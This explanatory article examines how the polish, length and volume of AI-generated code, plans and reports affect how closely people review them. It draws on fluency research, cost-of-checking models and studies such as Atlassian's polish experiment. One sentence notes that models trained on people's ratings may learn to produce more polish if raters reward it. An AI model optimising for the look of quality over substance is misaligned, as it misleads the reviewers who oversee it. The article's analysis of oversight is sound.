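# How the presentation and length of AI-generated output affect how closely people review it

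## What it means to review AI output, and how depth is measured

Reviewing AI output means reading something an AI system has produced, such as code, a plan or a document, and deciding whether to accept it. Companies and open-source projects rely on review to catch AI systems' mistakes. Much of the output reviewers now receive is long, fluent and neatly laid out, and researchers have asked whether those qualities lead people to approve it on a general impression instead of checking it. To answer that, they need to distinguish close reviews from shallow ones, but no instrument measures the difference directly.

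An engineer at an insurance company might start her morning with three AI-generated items to approve: a 40-line change to the code that calculates refunds, a two-page plan for a new web page where customers can look up the status of a claim, and a 200-page report on whether the company should replace its claims software. All three have clean grammar and sensible structure, and she will end up marking each one "approved" in some form. But she is vouching for something different each time, and what she can check it against also differs.

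### What approval certifies

The code change reaches her as a pull request, a set of changes that someone submits for approval before it joins the project's main code. *Pull requests*, in the documentation for the widely used code-hosting site GitHub, lists what she finds there: a description, the discussion so far, the history of the change, the results of automated tests, and the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. GitHub's *About comparing branches in pull requests* explains that added lines appear in green with a plus sign and removed lines in red with a minus sign. She can open the whole file when the changed lines make no sense on their own.

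On GitHub, an approval means that the change is ready to merge. Google, which requires review for almost every change to its code, requires three kinds of approval. A reviewer must agree that the code does what its author says and that another engineer can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase must agree that the change belongs there, and someone qualified in the programming language must agree that it follows Google's style rules. One person often gives all three approvals.

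To check the claim that the code works, the engineer can run the program and look at the tests, which are small programs that feed the code chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. But a passing test only covers the cases its writer thought of, and the fault may be in how the 40 new lines interact with old ones that the diff leaves out. GitHub's *Giving reviews* says that a thorough review goes beyond reading the diff from top to bottom.

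The plan comes from a coding agent, an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands with limited human direction. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes how the agent in that company's product reads the relevant files, makes edits, runs tests and repeats until it has finished the task. In plan mode, the agent may read files and ask questions but not modify files. It produces a list of intended steps for a person to approve or edit, and starts work once the person approves. In Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, the person also decides at approval how much she will see afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, she can approve each edit individually or let the agent proceed while a second AI model checks its actions.

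Anthropic's training lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* contains a sample plan for such a claims page, and the plan is much shorter than two pages. It names three files, divides the work into three steps, and includes a warning that an existing system accepts only 50 requests per second, so the new page must store results instead of requesting them each time. It lists two proofs of success, a test covering the four states a claim can be in and a screenshot to compare with the approved design.

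None of this code exists yet, so the engineer can't run anything and can only check the plan against her intentions and what she knows of the constraints. For example, she might ask whether there really are four claim states, or whether other programs already use most of the 50 requests. The lesson suggests asking the agent what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which alternatives it rejected. Missing steps are the hardest faults to see in a plan. The sample also lists the test file that serves as proof among the files the agent will change, which is a subtler problem. The lesson has reviewers check the eventual diff against the approved plan, so any mistake she lets through now becomes part of the standard for that check.

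The report has no tests and nobody will run it later, so a false sentence can't reveal itself by crashing a program, as a wrong line of code sometimes does. By approving the report, she vouches that its facts are right, that its sources exist and support what it attributes to them, and that the recommendation follows. She can open the sources, redo the arithmetic and ask colleagues who know the current system, but each check is a separate task. If each of the 200 pages makes five checkable claims, and each claim takes three minutes to check, checking all 1,000 would take 50 hours. Nobody will do that, so in practice she checks a sample, and her approval rests on those passages and a judgement that the rest looks sound.

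### Presentation, length and volume

Presentation means the features of an output that can change while its claims or behaviour stay the same, such as wording, formatting, headings, order, tone and visible citations. Polish is the part of presentation that makes an output look good, meaning correct grammar, professional wording and tidy formatting, whatever the quality of the content. Length is the size of one item, and volume is the number of items waiting for review. For example, 2,000 changed lines can arrive as one pull request or as 50 pull requests of 40 lines each. The single large pull request requires the reviewer to keep a lot in her head at once. She can finish each small one in a sitting, but she has to make 50 decisions.

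A reviewer may approve bad work because it reads well, because it is too long to finish, or because forty other items are waiting. Distinguishing these causes matters because fixing one can make another worse. Splitting a large change into small ones shortens each item but lengthens the queue. Removing a document's headings might make it less impressive, but would surely make it slower to search.

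In practice, presentation and length overlap. In most programming languages, an agent can re-indent a 400-line file without changing what the program does, and the diff may then show 400 deleted lines and 400 added ones. Only the presentation has changed, but the reviewer has a longer diff to read. GitHub has a setting that hides such whitespace changes. In prose, headings, summaries and explanations add words, so an experimenter who compares a polished version of a text with a rough one has to keep the two equally long. Otherwise, either the polish or the length could explain the result.

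### What researchers can observe

Review depth is how much of an output a reviewer examines closely enough to find a fault in it. Researchers only ever see proxies for it. The nearest is the detection rate, the share of known faults that reviewers find. In experiments the researchers usually plant the faults, because in real work nobody knows the full number. If the faults lie evenly through the text, then on average

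*d* = *e* × *r*

where *d* is the detection rate, *e* the share of the text that the reviewer examines closely, and *r* the chance that she recognises a fault in a passage she has examined closely. Depth is *e*, but the experiment yields *d*. A detection rate of 30 per cent fits someone who studied everything and recognised three faults in ten. It fits equally well someone who studied half and recognised six in ten. Comparing two versions of the same material with similar reviewers helps, since *r* should then stay about the same, unless the presentation itself makes faults harder to recognise. Detection rates also ignore false alarms: a reviewer who objects to every line will find every fault. And people who know that they are taking part in an experiment may read more carefully than they do at work.

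Studies measure review time in different ways. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) distinguishes the time a change spends in review, including waiting, from the time reviewers actively spend looking at it, and both from the total time until the change is closed. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, use the hours between the opening of a pull request and the submission of a review. That interval grows when the reviewer reads more slowly, but also when the reviewer is away. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026) uses a similar interval, from the first request for review to acceptance, to measure how fast the process runs. A long interval is therefore a sign of delay in that study, but might be taken as a sign of careful review in another. Even active time is ambiguous, since twenty minutes on a page may mean that the reviewer was diligent,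 that the writing was confusing, or that the reviewer took a phone call and left the window open.

Reading speed, the length of a text divided by the time spent on it, is better at ruling out a thorough review than at confirming one. At 300 words a page, the engineer's report is 60,000 words long and takes four hours to read at 250 words a minute. If she approves it after 40 minutes, she would have had to read 1,500 words a minute, so we can safely conclude that she skipped most of it. Four hours would show only that she had time to read the whole report, and she could have read every word without checking any of the claims.

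Eye tracking measures reading more directly than timing a review does. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) explains the two basic measures for code, fixations and saccades. A fixation is a pause of the eye on one point for more than 200 milliseconds, and the total fixation time on a piece of code indicates how long the reviewer spent processing it. A saccade is the jump between two fixations. Long jumps suggest scanning and skipping, while short ones suggest close inspection. Short jumps also occur when the content is difficult, so eye tracking, like timing, can confuse difficulty with careful review.

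*Desirable Unfamiliarity* (2025), a study of people working with dictated text, distinguishes sustained reading of prose, in which the eye moves forward in short steps through at least three fixations, from hopping between non-adjacent words. It treats jumps back to earlier words as a sign of effort. Careful reviewers also look away from the report to open sources, and they will appear inattentive if the tracker covers only the report.

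Most large studies don't use eye trackers and rely on data stored by the review software, usually taking comments as a proxy for depth. A simple count gives every comment equal weight, but *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that reviewers who face large changes or lack experience often comment on trivial matters such as coding style and leave deeper problems undiscussed. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) tried to separate real criticism from workflow remarks like "lgtm" (looks good to me), but gave up because their annotators disagreed too often about which were which. They did manage to separate out comments that give orders to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check. Studies usually call a review substantive if it has at least one comment written by a human, so a review that says only "thanks" can count.

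Larger changes give people more to comment on, which is why some researchers divide. Comments per thousand lines is

1,000 × (human review comments) ÷ (lines changed).

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, count the comments that humans attach to particular lines, up to 20 per reviewer per pull request, and divide by the number of lines changed in the pull requests that a human reviewed. The cap keeps one argumentative thread from dominating the rate. Because the denominator excludes unreviewed pull requests, a team that stopped reviewing its biggest and least discussed changes would see its rate rise. The rate therefore needs to be read alongside review coverage, the share of pull requests that receive at least one review. A low rate does not prove neglect either, since good code attracts few comments, as does a machine-generated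 file that nobody needs to read.

Researchers can use other measures for plans and documents. They can count the edits a person makes before approving, but a good plan may need no edits, and many edits to a report may change only its punctuation. They can also record clicks on cited sources, but a click shows only that someone opened the page, not that they compared it with the claim, and a reader who already knows the source may not click. Code review has a similar measure in the GitHub checkbox that marks a file as viewed. Ticking it also collapses the file, so a reviewer may tick it to reduce clutter without having read the file.

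The remaining case is silent approval, where a human approves without a written comment. The reviewer may have read closely and found no problems, discussed the change in person, or not read it at all. Duma and colleagues class pull requests without comments as not reviewed, but say they have no empirical basis for telling unreviewed pull requests from those reviewed without comment.

These weaknesses matter more because the proxies can diverge. Suppose the insurance engineer reviews ten pull requests in March and ten in June, and the June ones are three times as long.

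| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Lines per pull request | 200 | 600 |
| Active minutes per pull request | 12 | 24 |
| Comments in total | 12 | 18 |
| Seconds per line | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 6 | 3 |

Her reviews have become twice as thorough by minutes per pull request, but half as thorough by comments per thousand lines. She may well be skimming. But if 400 of the 600 lines in each June change merely rename something, and she can dismiss them in a minute, then the other 200 lines got 23 minutes of her attention, nearly double what the same amount of code got in March. It is also possible that the agent has improved and she has less to object to. The table is consistent with all of these explanations, and comparisons between years are ambiguous in the same way wherever the changes themselves have grown.

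Another way to assess a review is to question the reviewer. Bodkin and colleagues warn that steady figures are not evidence of good understanding, and that changes in them do not prove understanding has been lost. They propose that auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work, who must explain its design, behaviour and failures without help from an AI system. The meeting is called at short notice, to discourage cramming, and might last up to ninety minutes. This tests understanding, which overlaps with review depth but is not the same, because an engineer can explain a design well and still have missed an error in a single line. Questioning people is also far too slow for the tens of thousands of approvals in a large project's history, so researchers studying those have to rely on timestamps and comments.

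## Theory: why readers let form stand in for content

Suppose the insurance engineer approves a faulty change to the refund code after eight minutes, without writing a comment. She may have assumed that the logic was sound because the code was tidy. She may have suspected a fault but decided that finding it wasn't worth an afternoon's work. Or she may have had only eight minutes before her next meeting. The review software would have the same record in each case. Psychologists and economists have theories about all three explanations (misjudgement, effort and overload), and these theories differ on what would have made her look harder.

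### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Misjudgement begins with processing fluency, or how easy a text feels to read and take in. Much of that ease has nothing to do with content. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists sources such as the contrast between print and background, the font, legible handwriting and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. A reader can feel the ease without noticing its source, and may mistake it for a sign that the statement is true.

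In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Some statements appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which are easy to see, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to see. The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance, and the clearer ones significantly more often than chance. The effect was small, around 0.13 standard deviations, or roughly a quarter of the average effect of showing people a statement repeatedly.

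*Judging Truth* describes two things besides ease that people use to judge whether a claim is true. Most claims they meet are true, so they lean towards accepting new ones. They can also compare a claim with what they remember, though they don't always do it. Few undergraduates remember anything about Osorno, so ease can sway them more. The engineer is in much the same position when the 200-page report describes a software vendor she has never heard of, but she is in a far better one when an agent edits code that she wrote last year.

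The effect also seems to depend on contrast between items, which Wänke and Hansen (2015) call relative processing fluency. Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) showed people claims with or without a photograph related to the subject. The photographs made claims seem truer only when each person judged both kinds. If that holds for prose, a report that is smooth throughout should seem little truer for it once the reader is used to the style, but it might still seem truer next to a colleague's rough notes.

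People can also unlearn the link between ease of processing and truth. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate ease with falsehood, and participants learned this more readily when the ease came from colour contrast than from repetition. A reviewer might learn the same lesson from polished AI reports, but only if she discovers enough of their errors. The tasks in these experiments differ greatly from reviewing a report, but researchers have since varied the polish of written work directly, in one case with 903 people.

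### Does hard-to-read text make people careful?

If people are more inclined to believe easy text, they might be more suspicious of hard text, and a company could improve review by making AI output slightly unpleasant to read. Four experiments by Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) seemed to support this idea. The researchers reported that people relied less on first impressions and reasoned better when the material was in a degraded font or awkward lettering, or when they were made to furrow their brows. They proposed that difficulty prompts analytic thinking.

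The best known of these experiments used the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three short maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one problem, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and students have to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right one is 5. Of the 40 Princeton students who took the test, those who got it in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 problems on average, and the others solved 1.90.

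*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Across 7,367 people, the average number of problems solved was 1.42 in the hard-to-read font and 1.43 in the normal one. The confidence interval allowed for a benefit of at most 0.05 problems, and none of the 16 repeats found a significant gain.

They also traced the original result to the widgets problem alone. Sixteen of 20 students solved it in the hard-to-read font, compared with 4 of 20 in the normal font. But half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved it, so the normal-font group had probably done unusually badly. If that group had solved it at the usual rate, the experiment's p-value would have been 0.36 instead of 0.03, and the result would not have been statistically significant.

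Alter and his co-authors later suggested that hard-to-read fonts help only able people, since extra thought doesn't help someone who can't solve the problem. Meyer and colleagues tested this idea in several ways. Yale students scored 2.09 in the hard font and 2.16 in the normal one. In two of the experiments, participants could revise their answers after a hint that the tempting ones were wrong, and 2,145 of them then solved all three problems. Even in this group, the scores before the hint were 2.45 and 2.46 in the two fonts.

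The hard font slowed people down, from about 50 seconds to 53, but didn't make them more accurate. They may still have used the extra time to think harder. Meyer and colleagues also cite studies in which hard fonts neither lowered people's confidence in their answers nor widened their pupils, which tend to dilate during mental effort.

Other tasks gave similar results. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated one of the 2007 experiments, on logical syllogisms, in Many Labs 2, a large collaborative replication project. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists the new effect as −0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 in the original. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020) found in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* that hard-to-read fonts did not help with non-maths problems either. Meyer and Frederick reproduced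 an effect of fonts on football bets, but it was tiny and disappeared when they worded the question differently.

The original claim still circulates. Collins (2025), in *The study that just won't die*, quotes a new *Harvard Business Review* article that recommends harder-to-read fonts in AI transcription tools, saying they help people find and correct errors. He traces the advice to the 2007 experiments, which by then had 1,442 citations, against 349 and 139 for the two main sets of replications. The advice therefore rests on maths problems, which are a poor stand-in for proofreading a transcript. A slower reader might notice more wrong words in a transcript, but that would need its own experiment.

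*The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency in the monitoring and control of reasoning* (Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes how easily an answer comes to mind (answer fluency) from how easily the print reads (perceptual fluency). Readers of AI output see an answer before they have thought about the question, so answer fluency may affect them more than the font does.

A company that deliberately made its AI output harder to read would therefore probably slow its reviewers down and gain nothing. The finding that clear statements seem truer doesn't depend on whether readers think more carefully, because the students judging "Osorno is in Chile" had no way to check it. Ease of reading may make a reviewer believe a claim slightly more without changing how she reasons about it, and the failed replications don't rule out this weaker form of misjudgement.

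### Quantity and effort as signs of quality

Length can also mislead readers, because it is easier to see than the quality of an argument. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people who have met strong arguments mostly in long messages may learn a rule that length implies strength. They cite a 1984 experiment by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, in which people who seemed to be relying on such rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three.

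How carefully people read depends partly on how much the subject matters to them. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied the quality of the arguments, the expertise of their source and the personal relevance of the topic. Participants' attitudes depended mostly on the quality of the arguments when the topic affected them, and on the expertise of the source when it didn't. The engineer should therefore be less impressed by length if she will have to use the new claims software herself.

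But readers who care about the outcome may still miss a false claim. As *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) explains, Petty and Cacioppo counted a message as strong if people who thought about it had mostly favourable thoughts, so a persuasive falsehood would count as strong. The experiments show that involved readers respond to an argument's content, but not that they notice when it is wrong.

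Bulk can also affect judgement when it is plainly irrelevant. Bell's *Can Irrelevant Quantity Information Influence Judgments of Productivity?* describes experiments that Josephs, Giesler and Silvera published in 1994. Participants crossed out every letter c in five paragraphs and put their pages in an outbox. Those whose pages were attached to journals, which made a thicker pile, rated themselves as more productive on average. In a later experiment, the effect appeared only while the pile was in full view. The participants were judging their own productivity, so this is only indirect evidence about how people check someone else's work.

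A related idea is the effort heuristic, the habit of judging a product by how much work went into it. Big Think describes a 2004 study by Kruger and colleagues in which people rated a poem more highly and put a higher price on it if they believed it had taken 18 hours to write instead of four. The study found a similar effect for paintings. FORRT's *The effort heuristic* reports that a 2023 replication reproduced the result for paintings, but failed to reproduce it for the poem at the first attempt and got mixed results at the second.

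*Of great art and untalented artists* (Cho and Schwarz, 2008) found that people infer quality from effort only if they have in mind the theory that good art takes effort, and not if they are thinking of talent instead.

The belief that good work takes effort can count against AI output. If the engineer knows that a system wrote the 200-page report in ten minutes, she should think less of it. She is more likely to be impressed if a colleague sends it under his own name, since she may assume he spent weeks on it.

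### What polish used to reveal

Readers had good reason to trust polish when it took a lot of work. Producing 200 clean pages took weeks, and someone who spent weeks on a report had probably checked some of its facts. In an essay on AI in organisations, Fahn and Li argue that length, polish and coherence used to be imperfect but informative signals of effort, and that because of AI they no longer are.

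A little arithmetic shows how much information a reader can lose. Suppose half of the reports that reach the engineer are careful work. When people wrote them all by hand, say that 80 per cent of the careful reports looked polished, and 20 per cent of the careless ones. A polished report was then careful with probability

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80 per cent.

If AI systems write the reports, so that 95 per cent of careful ones and 90 per cent of careless ones look polished, the same calculation gives a polished report a 51 per cent chance of being careful. Looking at the polish is then hardly better than ignoring it. If the engineer keeps her old habits, she will think that a polished report has a 20 per cent chance of being careless, when the real chance is 49 per cent. Developers also train models on people's ratings, so if raters reward polish, models may learn to produce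 more of it.

### When checking is worth the cost

A reviewer might know all this and still not check. Checking is worthwhile only while

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance, as she believes it, that the output contains a fault, *q* is the chance that she would find it, *L* is the loss that it would cause and *c* is the cost of looking. We can measure both *L* and *c* in minutes of work.

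Suppose the engineer reads code closely at 5 lines a minute, so a 60-line change takes her 12 minutes. Each line has a 0.2 per cent chance of containing a fault, so the probability *p* that the change contains one is about 11 per cent. If she has an even chance of finding a fault that is there, and missing it would lose the company five hours, then reviewing the change saves 0.113 × 0.5 × 300 = 17 minutes on average. That is more than the 12 minutes it takes, so she should review it. If she sees that the code is tidy and concludes that *p* is only 5 per cent, the expected saving drops to 7.5 minutes and she should skip the review. Her decision would be sensible given her estimate of *p*, but the estimate would be too low because she based it on the code's tidiness.

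Length raises both *c* and *p*. A 600-line change takes two hours to check and has a 70 per cent chance of containing at least one fault. Suppose the company only has to withdraw and repair the release once, however many faults it contains, so *L* is still five hours. With the same *q*, the expected saving is 105 minutes, less than the 120 minutes that checking takes. She would then approve this change without a careful check, even though it is probably faulty, while still carefully checking the shorter one, which is probably fine.

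That result depends on one repair fixing all the faults. If each fault takes its own five hours to repair, the time she can expect to save by checking and the time checking takes both grow tenfold, so length alone gives her no reason to skip the check. Length could still discourage her from checking if each line takes longer to check in a bigger change, which seems likely when the new lines affect one another.

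*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) adds the option of ignoring a document. Let *s* be the chance that the document is right, *V* the value of using it if it is, and *D* the damage from using it if it isn't. Verifying beats ignoring when *s* is at least *c* ÷ *V*, and beats trusting when *s* is at most 1 − *c* ÷ *D*. With *V* at 10 hours and *D* at 30, a reader who can verify in three hours should do so whenever *s* is between 30 and 90 per cent. If verifying takes six hours, the range narrows to between 60 and 80 per cent. If it takes more than seven and a half hours, trusting or ignoring the document is always better than verifying it. A full check of the engineer's report would take 50 hours, far above that limit.

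A reviewer can also check only partially. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that early checks catch conspicuous errors, while deeper ones, such as redoing a calculation or consulting an expert, take more and more effort. In one of its example cost functions, the last step towards a complete check takes twice as much effort as the first. Polish may make shallow checks less useful. A rushed human author leaves spelling mistakes and broken tables, which are easy to spot and suggest that the rest needs a closer look. An AI system usually leaves neither, so the remaining errors are more often ones that need a deeper check to find.

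*Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how long a person should go on checking. Its main results follow if each extra minute catches the same fraction of the faults that remain. Suppose that this fraction is about 5 per cent and that a missed fault again costs 300 minutes. The engineer should stop once the remaining chance of a fault is 6.7 per cent, because another minute would then save only a minute. If the true chance at the outset is 20 per cent, her beliefs about it have these effects:

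| Chance of a fault, as she believes it | Minutes spent checking | Chance that a fault gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 22 | 6.7% |
| 10% | 8 | 13.3% |
| 5% | 0 | 20% |

A reviewer who trusts the AI too much therefore works faster and lets more faults through. Too much suspicion wastes time, but underestimating the risk is worse than overestimating it by the same factor. If she underestimates it by a factor of *m*, the extra loss is proportional to *m* − 1 − ln *m*, so the loss from a fourfold underestimate is about two and a half times that from a fourfold overestimate.

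The model also predicts that better AI won't necessarily reduce missed faults. A well-informed reviewer stops checking when the risk of a fault falls to 6.7 per cent, whether it started at 20 or 10 per cent. A better system therefore saves her time but doesn't reduce missed faults until its error rate is too low to justify any checking. Making the output easier to verify, for example with sources and tests, should reduce missed faults and total time. *Counting the Bandages* tests two of the model's predictions, on checking time and excessive trust, but the reviewers in those tests are AI systems, which may not behave as people do.

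Experiments with people suggest that how closely they check AI output depends partly on the effort it takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the AI's explanation and the money at stake all affected overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Earlier studies had found that explanations generally don't reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people consider whether an explanation is worth the effort of engaging with it, and one that takes as long to follow as solving the maze saves them nothing. A maze has one correct exit and takes little expertise to solve, so these studies are better evidence for the general principle than for how much a programmer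 or a lawyer would check.

Automated checks can have a similar effect to polish. Fahn and Li cite evidence that people scrutinise less once an algorithm has made an initial check, because they expect to gain less by looking. The reviewer is right to relax if the algorithm is good, since *p* really has fallen, but she is probably relaxing too much if it only checks formatting.

### When there isn't enough time

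So far the reviewer has been free to decide how long to look. Under overload she has a fixed amount of time, and the work doesn't fit into it. The share that she can read closely is

(minutes available × lines per minute) ÷ (lines to review)

up to a maximum of 1. At 5 lines a minute, 30 minutes is enough for all of a 60-line change, with 18 minutes to spare. In a 600-line change it covers 150 lines, so a fault placed at random has only a 25 per cent chance of lying in the part she reads. If she recognises six in ten of the faults in code that she examines closely, her detection rate falls from 60 per cent to 15. The prose in the change could be clumsy or elegant, and she could be fully aware of the danger, without altering that result.

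Splitting the same 600 lines into more changes also reduces how much she can review. If they arrive as ten changes of 60 lines, and she needs a minute to work out what each change is for, she has 20 of her 30 minutes left to read. In that time she can cover 100 lines, or 17 per cent instead of a quarter.

She could instead read all 600 lines at 20 lines a minute, four times as fast. But if she then recognises fewer than 15% of the faults, down from 60%, she would find more by reading a quarter of the change at the slower speed.

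Real faults aren't randomly distributed, and neither are the lines a good reviewer reads. The engineer would look at the refund calculation before the renamed variables, which should improve her odds of finding a fault. Her odds are worse when the fault is an interaction between distant parts of the change. If she has to read two particular lines to see that they conflict, and each independently has a 25 per cent chance of being in the part she reads, she will see both only about 6 per cent of the time.

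### How to tell the explanations apart

The three explanations overlap in practice, though each on its own leads to different predictions. Polish can lower the *p* in a cost calculation, and a queue of other work raises *c*, because time spent on one report is taken from the others. Shah and Oppenheimer (2008) argue that mental shortcuts mainly serve to reduce effort. If so, a reader may judge a report by its length because reading it properly takes too much effort. Fahn and Li similarly expect overloaded decision-makers to be tempted to rubber-stamp polished work.

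| | Misjudgement | Cost | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | The same or shorter for polished work | Shorter when checks are expensive or a fault seems unlikely | Stuck at the limit, however long the item |
| Confidence after approving | Too high, and higher for polished or longer work | In line with the risk the reviewer thinks she is taking | Low for the parts she hasn't read |
| Detection | Lower for polished work, even in passages she has read | Lower when checks are expensive or little is at stake | Normal in what she reads closely, zero in the rest |
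| What should help | Learning the true error rate | Cheaper checks or higher stakes | More time or less to review |

Confidence may be the most useful of these measures, because all three explanations allow for reviewers spending less time and detecting fewer errors. A reviewer misled by polish thinks the report is sound, while one who skipped a check to save effort, or ran out of time, should be able to say what she left unchecked. Experimenters would need to ask about particular passages, since asking "are you confident in this report?" invites people to defend the approval they have just given.

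Better detection when the stakes are raised would fit either misjudgement or cost. The cost inequality predicts more checking when *L* goes up, and Petty and colleagues' experiments suggest that people rely less on superficial signs when an issue affects them. Telling people the AI's true error rate on the task separates the two explanations better. It should improve detection if people had been trusting the polish, and change little if they already knew the risk and had decided to accept it.

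Giving a reviewer extra time is a good way to test whether she is overloaded, as long as she can't use it for something else. If the engineer gets two hours for the 600-line change instead of 30 minutes and finds four times as many faults, she had been short of time. If she still approves it after 30 minutes, she either thinks the code is fine or doesn't think a longer look is worth it. The researcher will have to ask her which.

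## Experiments with documents and written answers

The software company Atlassian has run the most direct test of whether polish hides faults in a document. In 2026 its research group, the Teamwork Lab, published an experiment in which 903 office workers each reviewed a colleague's proposal for cutting the number of requests to an IT help desk. The colleague proposed building a self-help website, and the researchers had planted two flaws in the plan. The proposal didn't say how to get employees to visit the site, and it measured success by the site's traffic instead of by the fall in requests. Readers need no technical knowledge to spot either flaw, but they have to think about whether the plan would work.

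Each worker received one of three versions at random. The first was rough. The second had AI polish, which included replacing plain words with business language. The third had the same polish, plus a line reading "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback.

Reviewers of the polished version were 22 per cent less likely than reviewers of the rough one to point out the missing plan, 15 per cent less likely to point out the wrong measure of success, and 18 per cent less willing to give feedback. But they thought better of the author and were 2.5 times as likely to consider the draft highly finalised.

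These reviewers spent 62 per cent more time on the polished version, reading it 31 per cent more slowly, yet reported fewer flaws. Their slower reading contradicts the usual worry that people skim tidy text and approve it. Neither misjudgement nor the effort of checking would lead us to expect a longer review, and nothing suggests that the reviewers were short of time.

The polish may have made the proposal harder to read. Business language is often denser than the plain words it replaces, so a text can look more professional but take more effort to understand. If so, we can learn little from the experiment about processing fluency, because the polished version was probably the less fluent one. The reviewers may have spent the extra minutes working out what the sentences meant, which left them no better at judging the plan.

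The polished version was probably also longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of polish from that of length. Atlassian gives no word counts, but we can estimate the difference from the two timing figures. If "31 per cent slower" means that reviewers read 31 per cent fewer words a minute, the polished text was 1.62 × 0.69 = 1.12 times as long as the rough one. If it means that each word took 31 per cent more time, the polished text was 1.62 ÷ 1.31 = 1.24 times as long.

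The reviewers may also have noticed the flaws and kept quiet. Atlassian used an AI model to code the written answers, so a reviewer probably counted as having found a flaw only if she mentioned it. People may see little point in criticising the central idea of a colleague's document if they think it is finished. The label's effect supports this reading. Although the proposal's wording didn't change, reviewers were as willing to criticise the labelled version as the rough draft, and the share who considered it highly finalised fell from 37 to 21 per cent. Atlassian says that the label almost entirely cancels the effect of polish, but it doesn't give a separate detection rate for the labelled version. That rate would show whether reviewers noticed more flaws or were only more willing to mention them.

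The size of the effects is also hard to judge, because Atlassian reports relative changes without the underlying rates. With about 300 people per version, whether a fall of 22 per cent is convincing depends on the starting rate. If half of the rough draft's reviewers mentioned the missing plan, then 39 per cent of the polished draft's reviewers did, and chance would rarely produce such a gap. If only a fifth mentioned it, the rate fell from 20 per cent to about 16, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

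The same problem affects Atlassian's claim that polish had little effect on managers and workers aged 46 or over, while workers under 30 and entry-level staff missed many more flaws. If a third of the reviewers were managers, each version had only about 100 of them, and in groups that small a fall from 50 to 39 per cent would usually not be statistically significant. All of these results come from a post on the website of Atlassian, which sells software for writing and sharing documents. The random assignment makes the experiment worth taking seriously, but somebody else should repeat it and publish the full figures.

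### Longer explanations and more confident readers

Experiments with short written answers have varied length more cleanly than experiments with whole documents. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read an AI system's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. In the experiments on length, 179 participants each judged answers to 40 questions. They saw long explanations, short ones or a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The median length was 9 words for the bare statements and, depending on the model, 24 to 34 for the short explanations and 64 to 115 for the long ones.

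Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in bare statements. Longer explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure was how often, given one right and one wrong answer, a participant had rated the right answer more likely to be correct. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Participants managed 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with bare statements, and the statistical test favoured no real difference between the two.

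The models' explanations left out information about which answers were likely to be right. The researchers could rank right answers above wrong ones about 75 to 78 per cent of the time by using the probabilities that a model assigns internally to its possible answers. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so 59 or 60 per cent of the time.

The participants had few other clues to go on. Most knew little about the subjects, and some of the multiple-choice questions were at a professional level. The researchers told participants in the trivia part not to look anything up. When participants in the multiple-choice part gave their own answers, they agreed with the AI 82 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the AI was right 39 per cent. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which are now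 old.

Treating length as a sign of strength did not help people spot errors here, because the AI could produce extra reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

### Explanations, sources and who opens them

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how people use such answers. It gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no style questions each, along with responses from an imaginary AI system called Theta. One question asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The questions were hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot answered any given one correctly. Each participant saw all eight combinations of a right or wrong answer, with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without three clickable sources, so Theta was right half the time.

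| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Minutes spent when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67% | 78% | 0.89 |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | 1.05 |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 1.39 |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 1.44 |

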